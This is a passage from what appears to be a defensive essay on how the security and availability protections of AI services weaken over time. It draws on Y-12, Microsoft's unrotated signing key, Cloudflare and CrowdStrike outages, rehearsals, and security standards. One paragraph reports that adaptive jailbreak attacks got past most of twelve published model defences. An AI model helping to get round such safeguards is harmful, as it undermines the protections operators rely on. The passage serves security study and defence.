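Speed is the largest difference. The German navy had to deliver new rotors and codebooks by hand to ships at sea, while an AI company can change a filter rule everywhere in hours. Attackers use software too, which reduces this advantage. We therefore can't infer how long a filter will last from the ten months for Enigma or the one month for Window. Faster changes also would not have helped the U-boats as long as the neutral position remained. Similarly, in FlipIt, the game of repeated takeovers, daily break-ins remain easy when the attacker can reuse the same way in.

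Replacing buildings is no faster now than it was in 1944, so Leuna's repair crews faced much the same problem as the crews who maintain Ukraine's power grid. Schweinfurt is a less hopeful precedent for AI, because Germany could use stockpiled bearings after a raid, while an AI company cannot stockpile answers to questions that users have not yet asked. The closest equivalent is spare accelerators at another site, which the company has to buy before the attack.

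## Why does protection weaken from the inside?

In the wartime cases, an enemy worked hard to defeat the protection, but protection can also weaken when nobody is attacking it. This happens because maintaining it takes money and effort every day, and on most days nothing happens to show whether the work was necessary. If two of the four independent layers in the earlier example stopped working, 1 in 100 attacks would get through instead of 1 in 10,000, but the service would look the same until somebody attacked.

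### How practice drifts towards an accident

The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave an influential explanation of this drift in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured daily work as movement within limits set by bankruptcy, overwork and accidents. Managers cut costs to stay clear of bankruptcy, and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs. Both habits move the work towards the point where an accident can happen. People immediately notice the money or time they save, but they usually can't see how close they are to an accident.

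Rasmussen expected layered defences to decay whenever the pressure to save money dominates. If someone skips a step in one layer, the other layers still hold, so nothing visible happens and the shortcut becomes routine. Whether it is safe depends on the shortcuts people in other departments are taking, which the person can't easily find out. One of his examples was the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The people responsible for the ship's design, loading, timetable and crew had each tried to save time or money, and none of them saw the combined effect.

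The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. After several earlier flights, engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The design did not allow for any damage, but the engineers came to accept the damage because the shuttle had always returned safely. Each time they accepted it, it became easier to accept again. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

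Some critics think Vaughan's account is too kind to the managers. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against launching in the cold, and managers overruled them. Rasmussen's model is hard to test because nobody can measure the distance to an accident beforehand, and investigators mostly look for drift in organisations that have already had one. Other organisations may have drifted just as far without an accident. The model can therefore help an operator decide what to inspect, but it can't predict when a defence will fail.

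### The break-in at Y-12

Y-12 is a US nuclear weapons site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that processes and stores uranium. It planned to spend about $150 million on security in the 2012 financial year. Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three anti-nuclear activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences and reached the building that holds most of the country's bomb-grade uranium. They painted slogans on the building and hit its wall with hammers.

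The table draws on the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012).

| Layer | What it should have done | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera | Show the part of the fence where the activists entered | It had been out of order for about six months |
| A further detection feature | Reveal intruders as soon as they entered the fenced zone | It was not working, and nobody knew since when |
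| Extra barrier | Slow intruders down | The government dropped it during construction |
| Patrols | Find intruders that the equipment missed | The security contractor had ended nightly patrols inside and reduced roving ones |
| Guards in the building | Look outside when an alarm sounded | One silenced the alarm without looking; another missed the activists on a camera that the rules did not allow for this purpose |
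| Officer sent to check | Secure the area | The officer noticed the activists only when they came up to the vehicle to surrender |

Managers knew much of the equipment was broken. The Department of Energy required staff to start repairing critical equipment within 24 hours, but Y-12 had put its cameras in a lower category. A senior contractor official said critical repairs should take five to ten days, but later admitted this was only a goal. Maintenance workers also had to install $85 million of new security equipment without extra staff, so the backlog of repairs to existing equipment grew. *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, from POGO, a group that campaigns against government waste, cites another finding by the inspector general, that Y-12 had spent more than $50 million on upgrades without developing the required method of managing its security systems together.

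When a device failed, the site used a stopgap, such as sending an officer to check whenever an alarm sounded there. Federal officials believed they couldn't demand a repair while a stopgap was in place, and one said that cost could mean that equipment was never repaired. The stopgaps also all relied on the same guards, whose patrols the contractor was cutting, so layers of protection that were meant to be separate could now fail from the same cause.

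Officials received a list of broken equipment every day, but nobody assessed the faults' combined effect on security. When staff tested a device, they checked only that it was sending a signal, not that all its functions worked. The site's quarterly reports to Washington were favourable because they relied on the contractors' self-assessments. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a 2011 evaluation rated security at Y-12 as "excellent" and "good".

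The inspector general finished the inquiry within about a month, and officials disputed some of the guards' statements. The guards had assumed the hammering came from maintenance workers, who they said often turned up at night without warning. Officials replied that there was a procedure for approving such work. But nobody disputed that the camera was broken, and the activists' success is strong evidence that the security layers had stopped working together.

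### The key that Microsoft stopped replacing

At Y-12, people neglected repairs because other work seemed more urgent. Microsoft stopped maintaining one of its defences because the maintenance had caused harm. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and private experts, described this in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

Microsoft signs users' login tokens with secret keys, and anyone who holds such a key can forge tokens. Microsoft replaced the keys for business accounts automatically, but replaced those for consumer accounts by hand, and not often. In 2021, after a major outage linked to this manual work, it stopped replacing the consumer keys altogether. It had no alarm for keys that were getting old.

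A Microsoft signing key from 2016, which the company had meant to retire in March 2021, still worked in May 2023. Storm-0558, a hacking group that the US Cyber Safety Review Board links to China, used it to forge tokens and read other people's email. The key should have opened only consumer mailboxes, but it also opened those of companies and governments, because Microsoft had begun to publish consumer and business keys in one place without properly updating the software that had to tell them apart. The group got into the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

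Pausing the manual work was a reasonable response to an outage, but leaving the pause without an end date was a mistake. Rasmussen's model may explain why it happened. Customers notice an outage within minutes, while an old key causes no visible trouble until somebody misuses it. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and criticised Microsoft's security culture, partly because other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked.

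Nobody has established how the group got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations, and nine months after discovering the intrusion it could not say which was right. If Microsoft had retired the key on time, the forged tokens would not have worked in 2023, however the group got it. But a group that could steal one key might also have stolen its replacement, so rotating keys might have made the intrusion harder without preventing it. Cloud Security Alliance's *Automation is Key* reports that Microsoft has since moved from manual to automatic key rotation.

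### When the protective tool causes the outage

Protective tools can also cause outages, as Cloudflare's bot filter once did. The filter scores each request by how likely it is to come from a program instead of a person. Every few minutes, software generates a new file listing the characteristics the filter should consider and sends it to the whole network.

On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions caused duplicate entries in this file (Cloudflare, 2025). The file normally listed about 60 characteristics, and the filter had room for 200. The faulty file exceeded that limit, so the software that handles customers' traffic crashed and returned errors. The main disruption lasted about three hours.

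The engineers first suspected an attack. Only some of the database servers had received the permissions change, so good and bad files alternated, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's machines, happened to go down at the same time, which made an attack seem more likely.

Seventeen days later Cloudflare caused a second outage while protecting customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers were releasing the protection gradually when they found that an internal testing tool could not handle it. They didn't need the tool then, so they turned it off, using a system that changes every server within seconds. This triggered a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted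 for 28 per cent of Cloudflare's web traffic. TechInformed notes that Anthropic's status page listed Claude.ai as unavailable that morning.

The security company CrowdStrike had caused a much larger failure on 19 July 2024. Its software monitors computers for signs of intruders, and CrowdStrike sent it a file of new detection rules. The rules referred to 21 pieces of data, but the software supplied only 20 and crashed when it tried to read the missing one. Because the software runs inside the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed with it. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had been affected. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, so staff had to repair them one at a time, and some airlines needed days to recover.

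Both companies released new software in stages but sent files and settings everywhere at once, because a new rule is most useful if it is in place before attackers arrive. But a file can crash a program just as surely as a bug in the program's code.

Attackers can also use a protective tool as a way in, as the group TeamPCP did in March 2026 with the security scanner Trivy and the gateway library LiteLLM. According to Lee, the group's program stole credentials for Amazon's cloud and the code-hosting site GitHub, which could give access to AI systems. Companies that promptly installed the latest version, as security experts usually advise, were more exposed than those that had not updated.

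Lee's suggested defences include signed software and reproducible builds. Thieves can defeat signing by taking over the maker's release system. With a reproducible build, outsiders can compile the published source code and check that the result is identical to the released file. This exposes anything added during the build, but it misses malicious code in the source. A customer can also wait a few days before installing a new version, so that others have time to notice a problem, though this leaves known flaws unfixed for longer.

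### Failing open or failing closed

When a filter stops working, it fails open if requests pass unchecked and fails closed if the service refuses them. Suppose a filter stops working for an hour in which a million requests arrive, 1,000 of them hostile. Failing closed refuses 999 honest requests for every hostile one it stops. This is worth doing only if a hostile request does more than 999 times as much harm as refusing an honest one.

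Cloudflare's bot filter is a good case for failing open, which means letting traffic through when the filter breaks. If it had done so in November, some unwanted programs would have reached customers' websites, but the websites would have stayed online. Cloudflare accepted in *Code Orange* (2025), its plan for preventing such outages, that the filter should have let the traffic through.

Identity checks should fail closed. If a gateway let everyone in when it could not verify tokens, strangers could read customers' conversations, and the operator could not undo that. A filter that stops a powerful model from helping with biological weapons should also fail closed, because a single answer might do more harm than an hour without service.

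If attackers could tell that the filter was down and sent 100,000 hostile requests in that hour instead of 1,000, failing closed would refuse only about ten honest requests for each hostile one. Attackers may also crash the filter to get past it if it fails open, or to cause an outage if it fails closed. Failing open is therefore safer when rate limits and memory quotas keep working without the filter.

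Software can often avoid failing either open or closed. Cloudflare's software now continues with the last working file if it can't read a new one, which the company calls "fail stale". It fails open or closed, depending on the product, only if there is no such file. An old bot file is nearly as good as a new one for a few hours. But the software could keep using old data for months without anyone noticing, so it needs an alarm that goes off when the data gets too old, which Microsoft's keys lacked.

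Operators also need to check what a broken filter sends to other systems. During the November outage, an older version of Cloudflare's traffic software kept running but gave every request a score of zero, which marks it as a bot. Customers who had chosen to block bots therefore turned away real visitors, so for them the filter failed closed without anyone having decided that it should.

### Does releasing changes in stages work?

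Suppose a faulty rule blocks all traffic and the operator needs ten minutes to notice and withdraw it. The service loses ten minutes of traffic if the rule has gone to everyone, but only the equivalent of six seconds if a staged release has reached 1 per cent of customers. However, a staged release delays protection for everyone else.

Cloudflare's view of this trade-off changed within weeks. After the November outage, it described fast releases of bot-filter data as critical because attackers change tactics quickly. In December, it wrote that it rarely needs to change the whole network almost instantly. The second view seems right for most changes. The change that caused the December outage only switched off a testing tool, so releasing it gradually would have had no downside. Engineers are most tempted to skip gradual release when a change looks harmless, so an operator should reserve the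 fast route for emergencies and require a second person's approval to use it.

An accident on 20 February 2026 gives some evidence that gradual changes limit damage. To make changes safer, Cloudflare had automated the removal of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted it to handle. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the new program was supposed to request a list of addresses awaiting deletion. A mistake in the request made the system return all addresses, and the program began to delete them. Because it deleted them gradually, it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks of addresses, roughly a quarter, when an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes.

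An instant change would have removed every block, but losing a quarter of them was still serious, and restoring the last of those took another four hours. This was not a full staged release, because no automatic check stopped the program. Cloudflare had not yet finished building the system that would check and reverse such changes automatically. The accident also shows that work on a remedy can cause an outage.

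In May 2026 Cloudflare announced it had completed the programme. Its software can now automatically reverse the configuration changes that it releases in stages. On one of its platforms, changes reach non-paying customers before paying ones. The company believes that the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before its systems detected it. That is plausible given how the fault spread, but nobody outside Cloudflare has published a measurement. The best evidence would be a count of faulty changes that the new system stopped early, compared with those that got through.

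### A way round the filter, and an end date for exceptions

Engineers sometimes have to bypass a protective tool to repair the service. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own security products, so in both 2025 outages these products kept some engineers from reaching the tools they needed. In November, many customers also could not log in to change their settings, because the login page used another Cloudflare product to check that visitors were human, and that product had failed.

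Before these outages, only a handful of people at Cloudflare had emergency access, and it covered few tools. The company has since built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 important services, and more than 200 employees practised using them in April 2026. The November outage provides some evidence that a bypass helps. At 13:05 engineers had two internal services bypass the newest version of the traffic software, and errors fell 85 minutes before they repaired the main fault.

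An intruder can also use a bypass, so it should require its own credentials, set off an alarm whenever someone uses it, and close automatically after a few hours. If it doesn't close automatically, a tired engineer may leave it open after the emergency, and it may become as permanent as the stopgaps at Y-12.

Every exception to a security rule needs an end date. If an operator grants four exceptions a month and never closes any, 96 will be open after two years. If each lasts a month, only about four will be open at a time, few enough for one person to review.

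The end date shouldn't always restore the old rule automatically. If Microsoft's manual key replacement had restarted by itself, it might have caused another outage. In such cases, a named manager should have to repair the process by the deadline or explain in writing why the exception must continue. Managers may still renew exceptions without thinking, so it helps if each renewal needs approval from someone more senior.

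Some evidence suggests that repair deadlines work. *Y-12 security update outlines improvements since July 28 intrusion* (Huotari, 2013) reports that after the break-in, Y-12 adopted a 24-hour standard for repairing critical equipment and cleared its backlog. But the site also replaced cameras, put the guards and the equipment under one contractor, and faced close scrutiny from Congress, so the deadline may explain only part of the improvement.

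### False alarms and tired staff

False alarms use up time staff need for real ones. The detector in an earlier example raised 10,980 alarms for a million sessions. At five minutes each, checking them would take an analyst 915 hours, or about 114 eight-hour shifts. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would reduce this to 21 shifts, provided the detector still caught as many attacks.

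Real attacks may be rarer than in that example. Lee assumes that between 0.01 and 5 per cent of requests to an AI service are malicious. If 0.01 per cent of sessions were malicious, only about one in 100 of the same detector's alarms would be correct. An analyst who checked 96 alarms in a shift would find about one real attack, and could easily come to expect the next alarm to be false.

Something like this may have happened at Y-12. Oak Ridge Today reports that members of Congress heard that frequent false alarms set off by animals might have "numbed" the guards. The evidence from hospitals is more systematic. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at an American children's hospital and found that nurses responded more slowly to an alarm the more false alarms they had heard in the previous two hours. The study was observational, so busy shifts may explain part of the delay.

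People can stay vigilant despite false alarms. The State Department discovered the 2023 intrusion through a rule its staff had written to flag unusual mailbox access. The rule had raised false alarms before, and this activity could also have been normal, but the staff investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft the same day. The rule depended on a detailed log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a more expensive licence, so many other victims could not have written a similar one.

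Operators can reduce false alarms without missing more attacks by combining alarms that have the same cause into a single case, such as alarms from 500 accounts that share a payment method. They can also repair or replace sensors that often go off for no reason. Raising the alarm threshold is easier, but it lets more attacks through unnoticed.

In a long campaign, staff also get tired. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators searching for submarines missed signals. In his laboratory task, people watched a moving pointer for two hours, and after about half an hour they began to miss more of its rare double jumps. This is good evidence for rotating staff at monitoring screens often, but it does not show how long an engineer can work well on a complicated repair, which is a different kind of task.

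Relief requires enough people. Staffing one post day and night takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four people at 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays and illness. Three such posts need about 15 people. A company with six could fill them only if each worked 84 hours a week, which might be possible for a few days but not for months. Oak Ridge had this problem long before the break-in. In 2005 the inspector general found that guards there regularly worked more than 60 hours a week, the limit for safe operations, and signed for training they had not received.

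Staff coming on duty also need to know what isn't working. Guards at Y-12 often learned that a camera was broken only when an alarm sounded and they tried to use it. A short written handover listing broken equipment and open exceptions would have told them at the start of the shift.

By May 2013, Y-12 had, by its own account, greatly reduced false alarms, repaired all the sensors along its fences and added staff to its alarm station. Huotari also mentions a government review that found improvement. The guards' habits seem to have changed less than the equipment. The DOE Office of Inspector General reported that, after the break-in, an inspector found a copy of a test for the guards in a patrol vehicle the day before some of them were due to take it. In June 2013, guards waved an unauthorised motorist through the main entrance.

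## How can an operator tell whether the defence still holds?

An AI operator could mistake a quiet month for proof that its defences work. A service can also be quiet because nobody is attacking it, because staff haven't noticed an intruder, or because someone has found a way in and is waiting. Good security ratings were similarly misleading at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant, which had them until three activists cut through its fences.

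Suppose the operator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a defence still works. Attackers try it twice a year on average, and staff would notice half of the attacks that got through. If the defence were broken, staff would notice one successful attack a year on average, and would have a 78 per cent chance of noticing none in three months. Three months in which staff notice no successful attack therefore raise the chance that the defence works only to 56 per cent, and a year raises it to 73 per cent.

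Tests are much more informative. If a test attack would get past a broken defence 80 per cent of the time, and a working defence would always stop it, three blocked attacks in one afternoon raise the chance that the defence still works to 99 per cent. This assumes the tests are independent, and it covers only attacks like the ones tested.

### What 30 successful rehearsals prove

If each rehearsal fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* rehearsals in a row succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record. The answer is close to

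3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 30 rehearsals without a failure, the operator can be 95 per cent confident only that the true failure rate is below about 10 per cent. If one of the 30 had failed, the limit would be about 15 per cent.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications. The rule also works for periods of time, so a provider that has had no serious outage in three years may still have a true average of one a year.

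Lowering the limit to 1 per cent takes 300 successful rehearsals, or nearly six years at one a week. By then the operator will have replaced most of the software, so the early results will no longer apply to the service it is running.

O'Reilly's *Case Summary* notes that the rule requires independent trials with a constant probability. An adapting attacker breaks both conditions because each failed attempt can improve the next. In experiments by Le and colleagues, for example, a filter that stopped most prewritten attacks failed against nearly all revised ones. Thirty blocked attempts from an old list therefore set no upper limit on the success rate of new methods.

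The rule can also be too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism. Suppose staff have rehearsed a three-step emergency procedure 30 times without a failure. Applied to the whole procedure, the rule gives a limit of about 10 per cent on the probability of failure. Applying it to each step and combining the results gives 27 per cent from the same 30 rehearsals.

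*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that such cautious limits can lead to bad decisions, and recommends using all the available information instead. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the expected rate after 30 successes is 1/32, or about 3 per cent. That figure is better for comparing the costs of two remedies than the 10 per cent limit, which is more useful for judging how high the failure rate could be. But the 3 per cent depends on the assumption that all rates were equally likely, which is hard to defend if similar systems have often failed.

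### Breaking parts of the service on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault to see whether the rest of the system keeps working. Netflix made the practice famous with Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers are available to help. A careful test starts with a small share of real traffic, compares the affected users with others, and stops automatically if the affected users get more errors.

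Some of these tests happen without the operator arranging them. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware fails daily, and sometimes hourly, in very large AI data centres, so the software that moves work away from a failed accelerator is constantly tested. Operators need to test for rarer faults deliberately, for example by slowing down the identity service or sending the gateway a damaged configuration file. Cloudflare could have found the fault behind its November 2025 outage by giving its bot filter a file with more than 200 entries.

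Testing with random faults is a poor substitute for an attack, because an attacker looks for the combination of faults that does the most damage. A service with 1,000 servers has 499,500 possible pairs, and testing one pair every working day would take about 2,000 years. Engineers can use a dependency table to choose the few combinations most likely to stop the service.

### Rehearsing the loss of a site

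Netflix also rehearses losing a whole AWS region. When a fault in Northern Virginia disrupted many AWS services in September 2015, Netflix reported only a brief disruption and credited these exercises. By 2018 it could move its traffic out of a region in under ten minutes, down from most of an hour.

Facebook's engineers reported in 2018 that they regularly used software to move all traffic out of entire data centres as a test. Over more than four years, the same software had helped them through more than 100 real outages. This is good evidence that rehearsals can keep a failover procedure working, although Facebook had far more spare capacity than most AI companies.

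Facebook had rehearsed losing a service, a data centre or a region, but never the network that links its data centres. On 4 October 2021, a maintenance command disconnected that network, and Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were down for about six hours.

A planned rehearsal also strains the surviving sites less than a real loss, because staff can move customers gradually. After a drone strike, those sites have to rebuild the KV cache for every interrupted conversation at once. Once a gradual rehearsal works, the operator should sometimes cut off a site abruptly at a busy hour. If it lacks the spare capacity to do this without turning customers away, it already knows that it couldn't absorb a real loss at that hour either.

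### Replacing every credential in an emergency

Hackers broke into Okta, a company that manages staff logins, in autumn 2023. Cloudflare, an Okta customer, replaced thousands of credentials that the break-in might have exposed, but missed one token and three service accounts. An intruder used them to enter Cloudflare's internal systems that November. Cloudflare then replaced every production credential, more than 5,000, as part of a wider clean-up that lasted into January.

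A rehearsal should therefore measure completeness as well as speed. If staff replaced all but four of 5,000 credentials, the success rate would be 99.92 per cent, but an intruder could still get in with one of the remaining four. At the end, staff should try every old credential and search the logs for programs that still rely on one. These checks can reveal accounts that nobody had listed.

Customers' keys take longer to replace because customers must install the new ones themselves. In March 2020 Let's Encrypt, which issues free website certificates, planned to cancel about three million certificates because of a software fault. It postponed more than a million of the cancellations because those websites had not yet replaced their certificates and would have stopped working normally. An AI company that cancelled all its customers' keys at once would have the same problem, so a rehearsal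 that included a few willing customers would give a more realistic estimate of the replacement time than one with staff accounts alone.

### Testers who know the defence

The most demanding test is to hire people to attack the service, tell them how its defences work and give them weeks to adapt. In 2023 a team from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ran a long test of this kind on another federal agency without warning its defenders. By CISA's account, the team entered through an unpatched web server and worked undetected for about five months. After the team told a few trusted contacts about the flaw, the agency still took more than two weeks to install the available patch.

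The best published figures for AI systems measure defences against unwanted model outputs rather than service outages. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested twelve defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks. Most had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks, but adaptive attacks got past most of the twelve more than 90 per cent of the time. No AI company has published comparable results for attacks on its serving infrastructure.

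The number of attempts blocked during a test is a poor measure of the defence, because testers may fail 500 times while learning and then succeed every time. A better measure is how much time and money they needed for their first success. If they first succeed in the fifth week, a two-week test would have recorded only blocked attempts.

Having two teams search separately can also help estimate how many weaknesses remain. Suppose one team finds 12 ways past the defences and the other finds 10, including four of the first team's 12. The second team has found a third of the first team's list. If it has also found a third of all the weaknesses, there are about 30, of which the two teams have found 18. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones.

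### Measures that reveal decay

*Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, a NIST guide (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021), suggests dozens of measures, including the time needed to install a patch, the time since the last exercise and the number of intrusions stopped at the edge of the network. The number of intrusions stopped is hard to interpret, because it rises when attacks become more common and leaves out the ones that succeeded.

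Five measures are especially useful for a service under sustained attack.

| Measure | Sign of decay | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice a bypass | It rises | It leaves out bypasses that nobody noticed |
| Time to replace a rule or key | It rises | A good average can hide one very slow replacement |
| Age of open exceptions | It rises | Staff can close an exception and reopen it under another name |
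| Share of alarms examined | It falls | Staff can examine alarms too quickly |
| Attacker's cost per hour of outage, compared with the defender's | It falls | Real attackers may pay less than testers, for example by using stolen keys |

The operator can correct the first measure by planting harmless bypasses without telling the staff on duty. If the staff find 14 of 20 within a week, the operator knows about the six they missed, which ordinary records would not show.

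Rotation can interfere with measurement. Ross and colleagues note that keeping resources for only a limited time can conflict with monitoring. For example, rebuilding a server every day may destroy the logs stored on it, so the operator should copy them to another machine first.

### A provider before and after a campaign

A hypothetical provider has three equal sites behind one gateway. From June to August, attackers use thousands of accounts to send it prompts that take a lot of compute to process. They cause three hours of outage in June, two in July and none in August. The provider takes the same measurements in May and September, and hires testers each time to estimate an attacker's costs.

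| Measure | May | September |
|---|---|---|
| Time a new rule holds | 12 days | 4 days |
| Time to notice a bypass | 1 day | 3 days |
| Time to release a replacement rule | 2 days | 3 days |
| Share of time protected, *a*/(*a* + *d*) | 80% | 40% |
| Share of alarms examined | 90% | 35% |
| Exceptions open for over 30 days | 2 | 17 |
| Time to replace all credentials | 9 hours | 30 hours |
| Share of demand that two sites can meet | 100% | 83% |
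| Testers' cost per hour of outage | $20,000 | $3,000 |
| Provider's loss per hour of outage | $200,000 | $200,000 |

Almost every measure is worse than in May, though managers might take the quiet August as a sign that they have won. An attacker with $60,000 could have caused three hours of outage in May. In September the same amount could cause 20 hours, which would cost the provider $4 million.

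If the same people did both tests, they already knew the service in September, which may explain part of the fall in their cost without any weakening of the defence. The provider should therefore give the next test to a team that includes newcomers.

Detection has probably slowed because staff are examining fewer of the alarms. If a bypass sets off one alarm a day and staff examine a random 35 per cent of alarms, they need on average 1/0.35, or about three days, to notice it. At 90 per cent they need about one day. The provider therefore decides first to group related alarms so that staff can again examine nearly all of them. This would raise the protected share from 40 to 50 per cent. Releasing replacement rules in one day instead of three would then raise it to 67 per cent.

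The provider then reviews the 17 old exceptions. Several of them give business partners detailed error messages, and attackers may have used these to learn how to get past new rules so quickly. These exceptions are easy to close. If rules then lasted 12 days again, the protected share would reach 86 per cent. If they still lasted only four days, the provider would have to look for another explanation.

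Replacing credentials takes longer because staff created emergency accounts during the campaign and didn't add them to the list. The provider deletes the accounts it no longer needs, adds the rest to the list and repeats the rehearsal within a month.

If the provider loses one site, the other two can no longer carry the whole service, because demand has grown by a fifth since May. New accelerators will take months to arrive. Until then, the provider prepares to move about 21 per cent of requests, if a site is lost, to a smaller model that needs a fifth as much computing. That would let the two remaining sites serve everyone.

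Whether to buy a second gateway is the most expensive decision. Suppose faults in the existing gateway cause five hours of outage a year, which cost the provider $1 million, and a second gateway would cost $600,000 a year. The second gateway would pay for itself if it prevented at least three of the five hours. That is likely if most faults affect one gateway at a time, but not if both gateways receive the same faulty configuration together. The provider should look up the causes of past gateway failures before buying a second gateway. If it buys one, it should update the two on different days.

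### What standards require

Few standards would make this provider take such measurements. In their guide, Ross and colleagues describe four goals: to anticipate attacks, withstand them, recover from them and adapt. They recommend "self-challenge", which includes fault injection and hired attackers. But private companies use the guide voluntarily and set their own targets, so a company could run one exercise every ten years and still be following it.

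In 2024, RAND defined five security levels that describe how capable an attacker a company can resist. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 criminal groups and insiders, and level 5 the top-priority operations of the world's most capable cyber institutions. The levels concern the theft of model weights, so a company could reach a high level and still suffer frequent outages. RAND has since extended the levels to cover research ideas, in a framework it calls "descriptive rather than prescriptive".

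The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes staff from AI companies, is turning level 5 into a standard. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

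Thiergart and colleagues name availability as an objective, but their draft standard has no sections on emergency planning, incident response or assessing whether controls work. They explain that the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, and that the full standard will build on existing government requirements. Those requirements already cover emergency planning, so later versions may add the missing sections.

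The draft standard fits a public service poorly in other ways. It is designed mainly for a company that uses AI to automate its own research, and its network has no outside connections. Each enclave that holds model weights must be in a single building, and large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted physical media. A company that lost its only enclave therefore couldn't send a backup of the model to a new one over the network, which would lengthen the outage.

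RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) deals more directly with serving models. It proposes level 5 sites with strictly separated systems and one-way data links, mainly for national security and emergency response. RAND believes companies can build these sites with proven technology, but that limited connections, fixed software and restricted access make them unsuitable for most uses. Fixed software gives intruders fewer openings but would make it harder to replace a rule quickly. RAND is still at the stage of recommending detailed design and prototypes, so there are no results yet from attacks or rehearsals at such a site.

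NIST's draft on AI data centres is more relevant to ordinary providers. Guo and Tomlinson criticise audits that rely on "point-in-time snapshots" and recommend continuous monitoring, which would detect a weakening defence sooner. But they set no schedule for rehearsals and no limits for any measure. They also acknowledge that AI data centres lack established security standards. The law firm Wiley expects the draft to shape what people demand of operators, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*.

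Comments on the draft closed on 25 September 2026, and no final version appears to have been published yet, so operators should treat the text as provisional. NIST is also preparing a set of security controls for AI systems and a cybersecurity profile for AI, which it released as a preliminary draft (NIST, 2025).

Since January 2025, European financial regulators have been able to require important banks to have hired attackers test their live systems at least every three years. Each test has an attack phase of at least 12 weeks, but at one test every three years, 30 tests would take a bank 90 years. The tests can include a bank's suppliers, so they may eventually reach some AI providers.

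### What outsiders can check

Customers and researchers can measure availability by sending a small request every minute from several countries. A service that promises 99.9 per cent availability can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month and still keep that promise. Comparing these results with the provider's status page shows whether the provider reports its failures honestly. But outside measurements can't show whether a service has plenty of spare capacity or is about to run out.

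Incident reports can show customers whether a provider learns from its failures. For example, OpenAI's report on its 25 July 2026 incident describes a faulty configuration that returned after engineers had removed it.

Customers can use hardware to check some of a provider's claims. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to support remote attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key to prove its identity and configuration to someone elsewhere. A customer could then confirm that a machine is running approved software, but not whether another site could take over if that machine's building lost power.

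Large customers can ask for more in their contracts, such as the date and result of the last site-loss rehearsal and the time the provider needed to replace its credentials. Providers have a fair reason not to publish everything, because an attacker who knows that staff take three days to notice a bypass knows how long an attack can safely last. A provider could publish the dates of its rehearsals and whether customers lost service, and let an independent auditor check the more sensitive figures.
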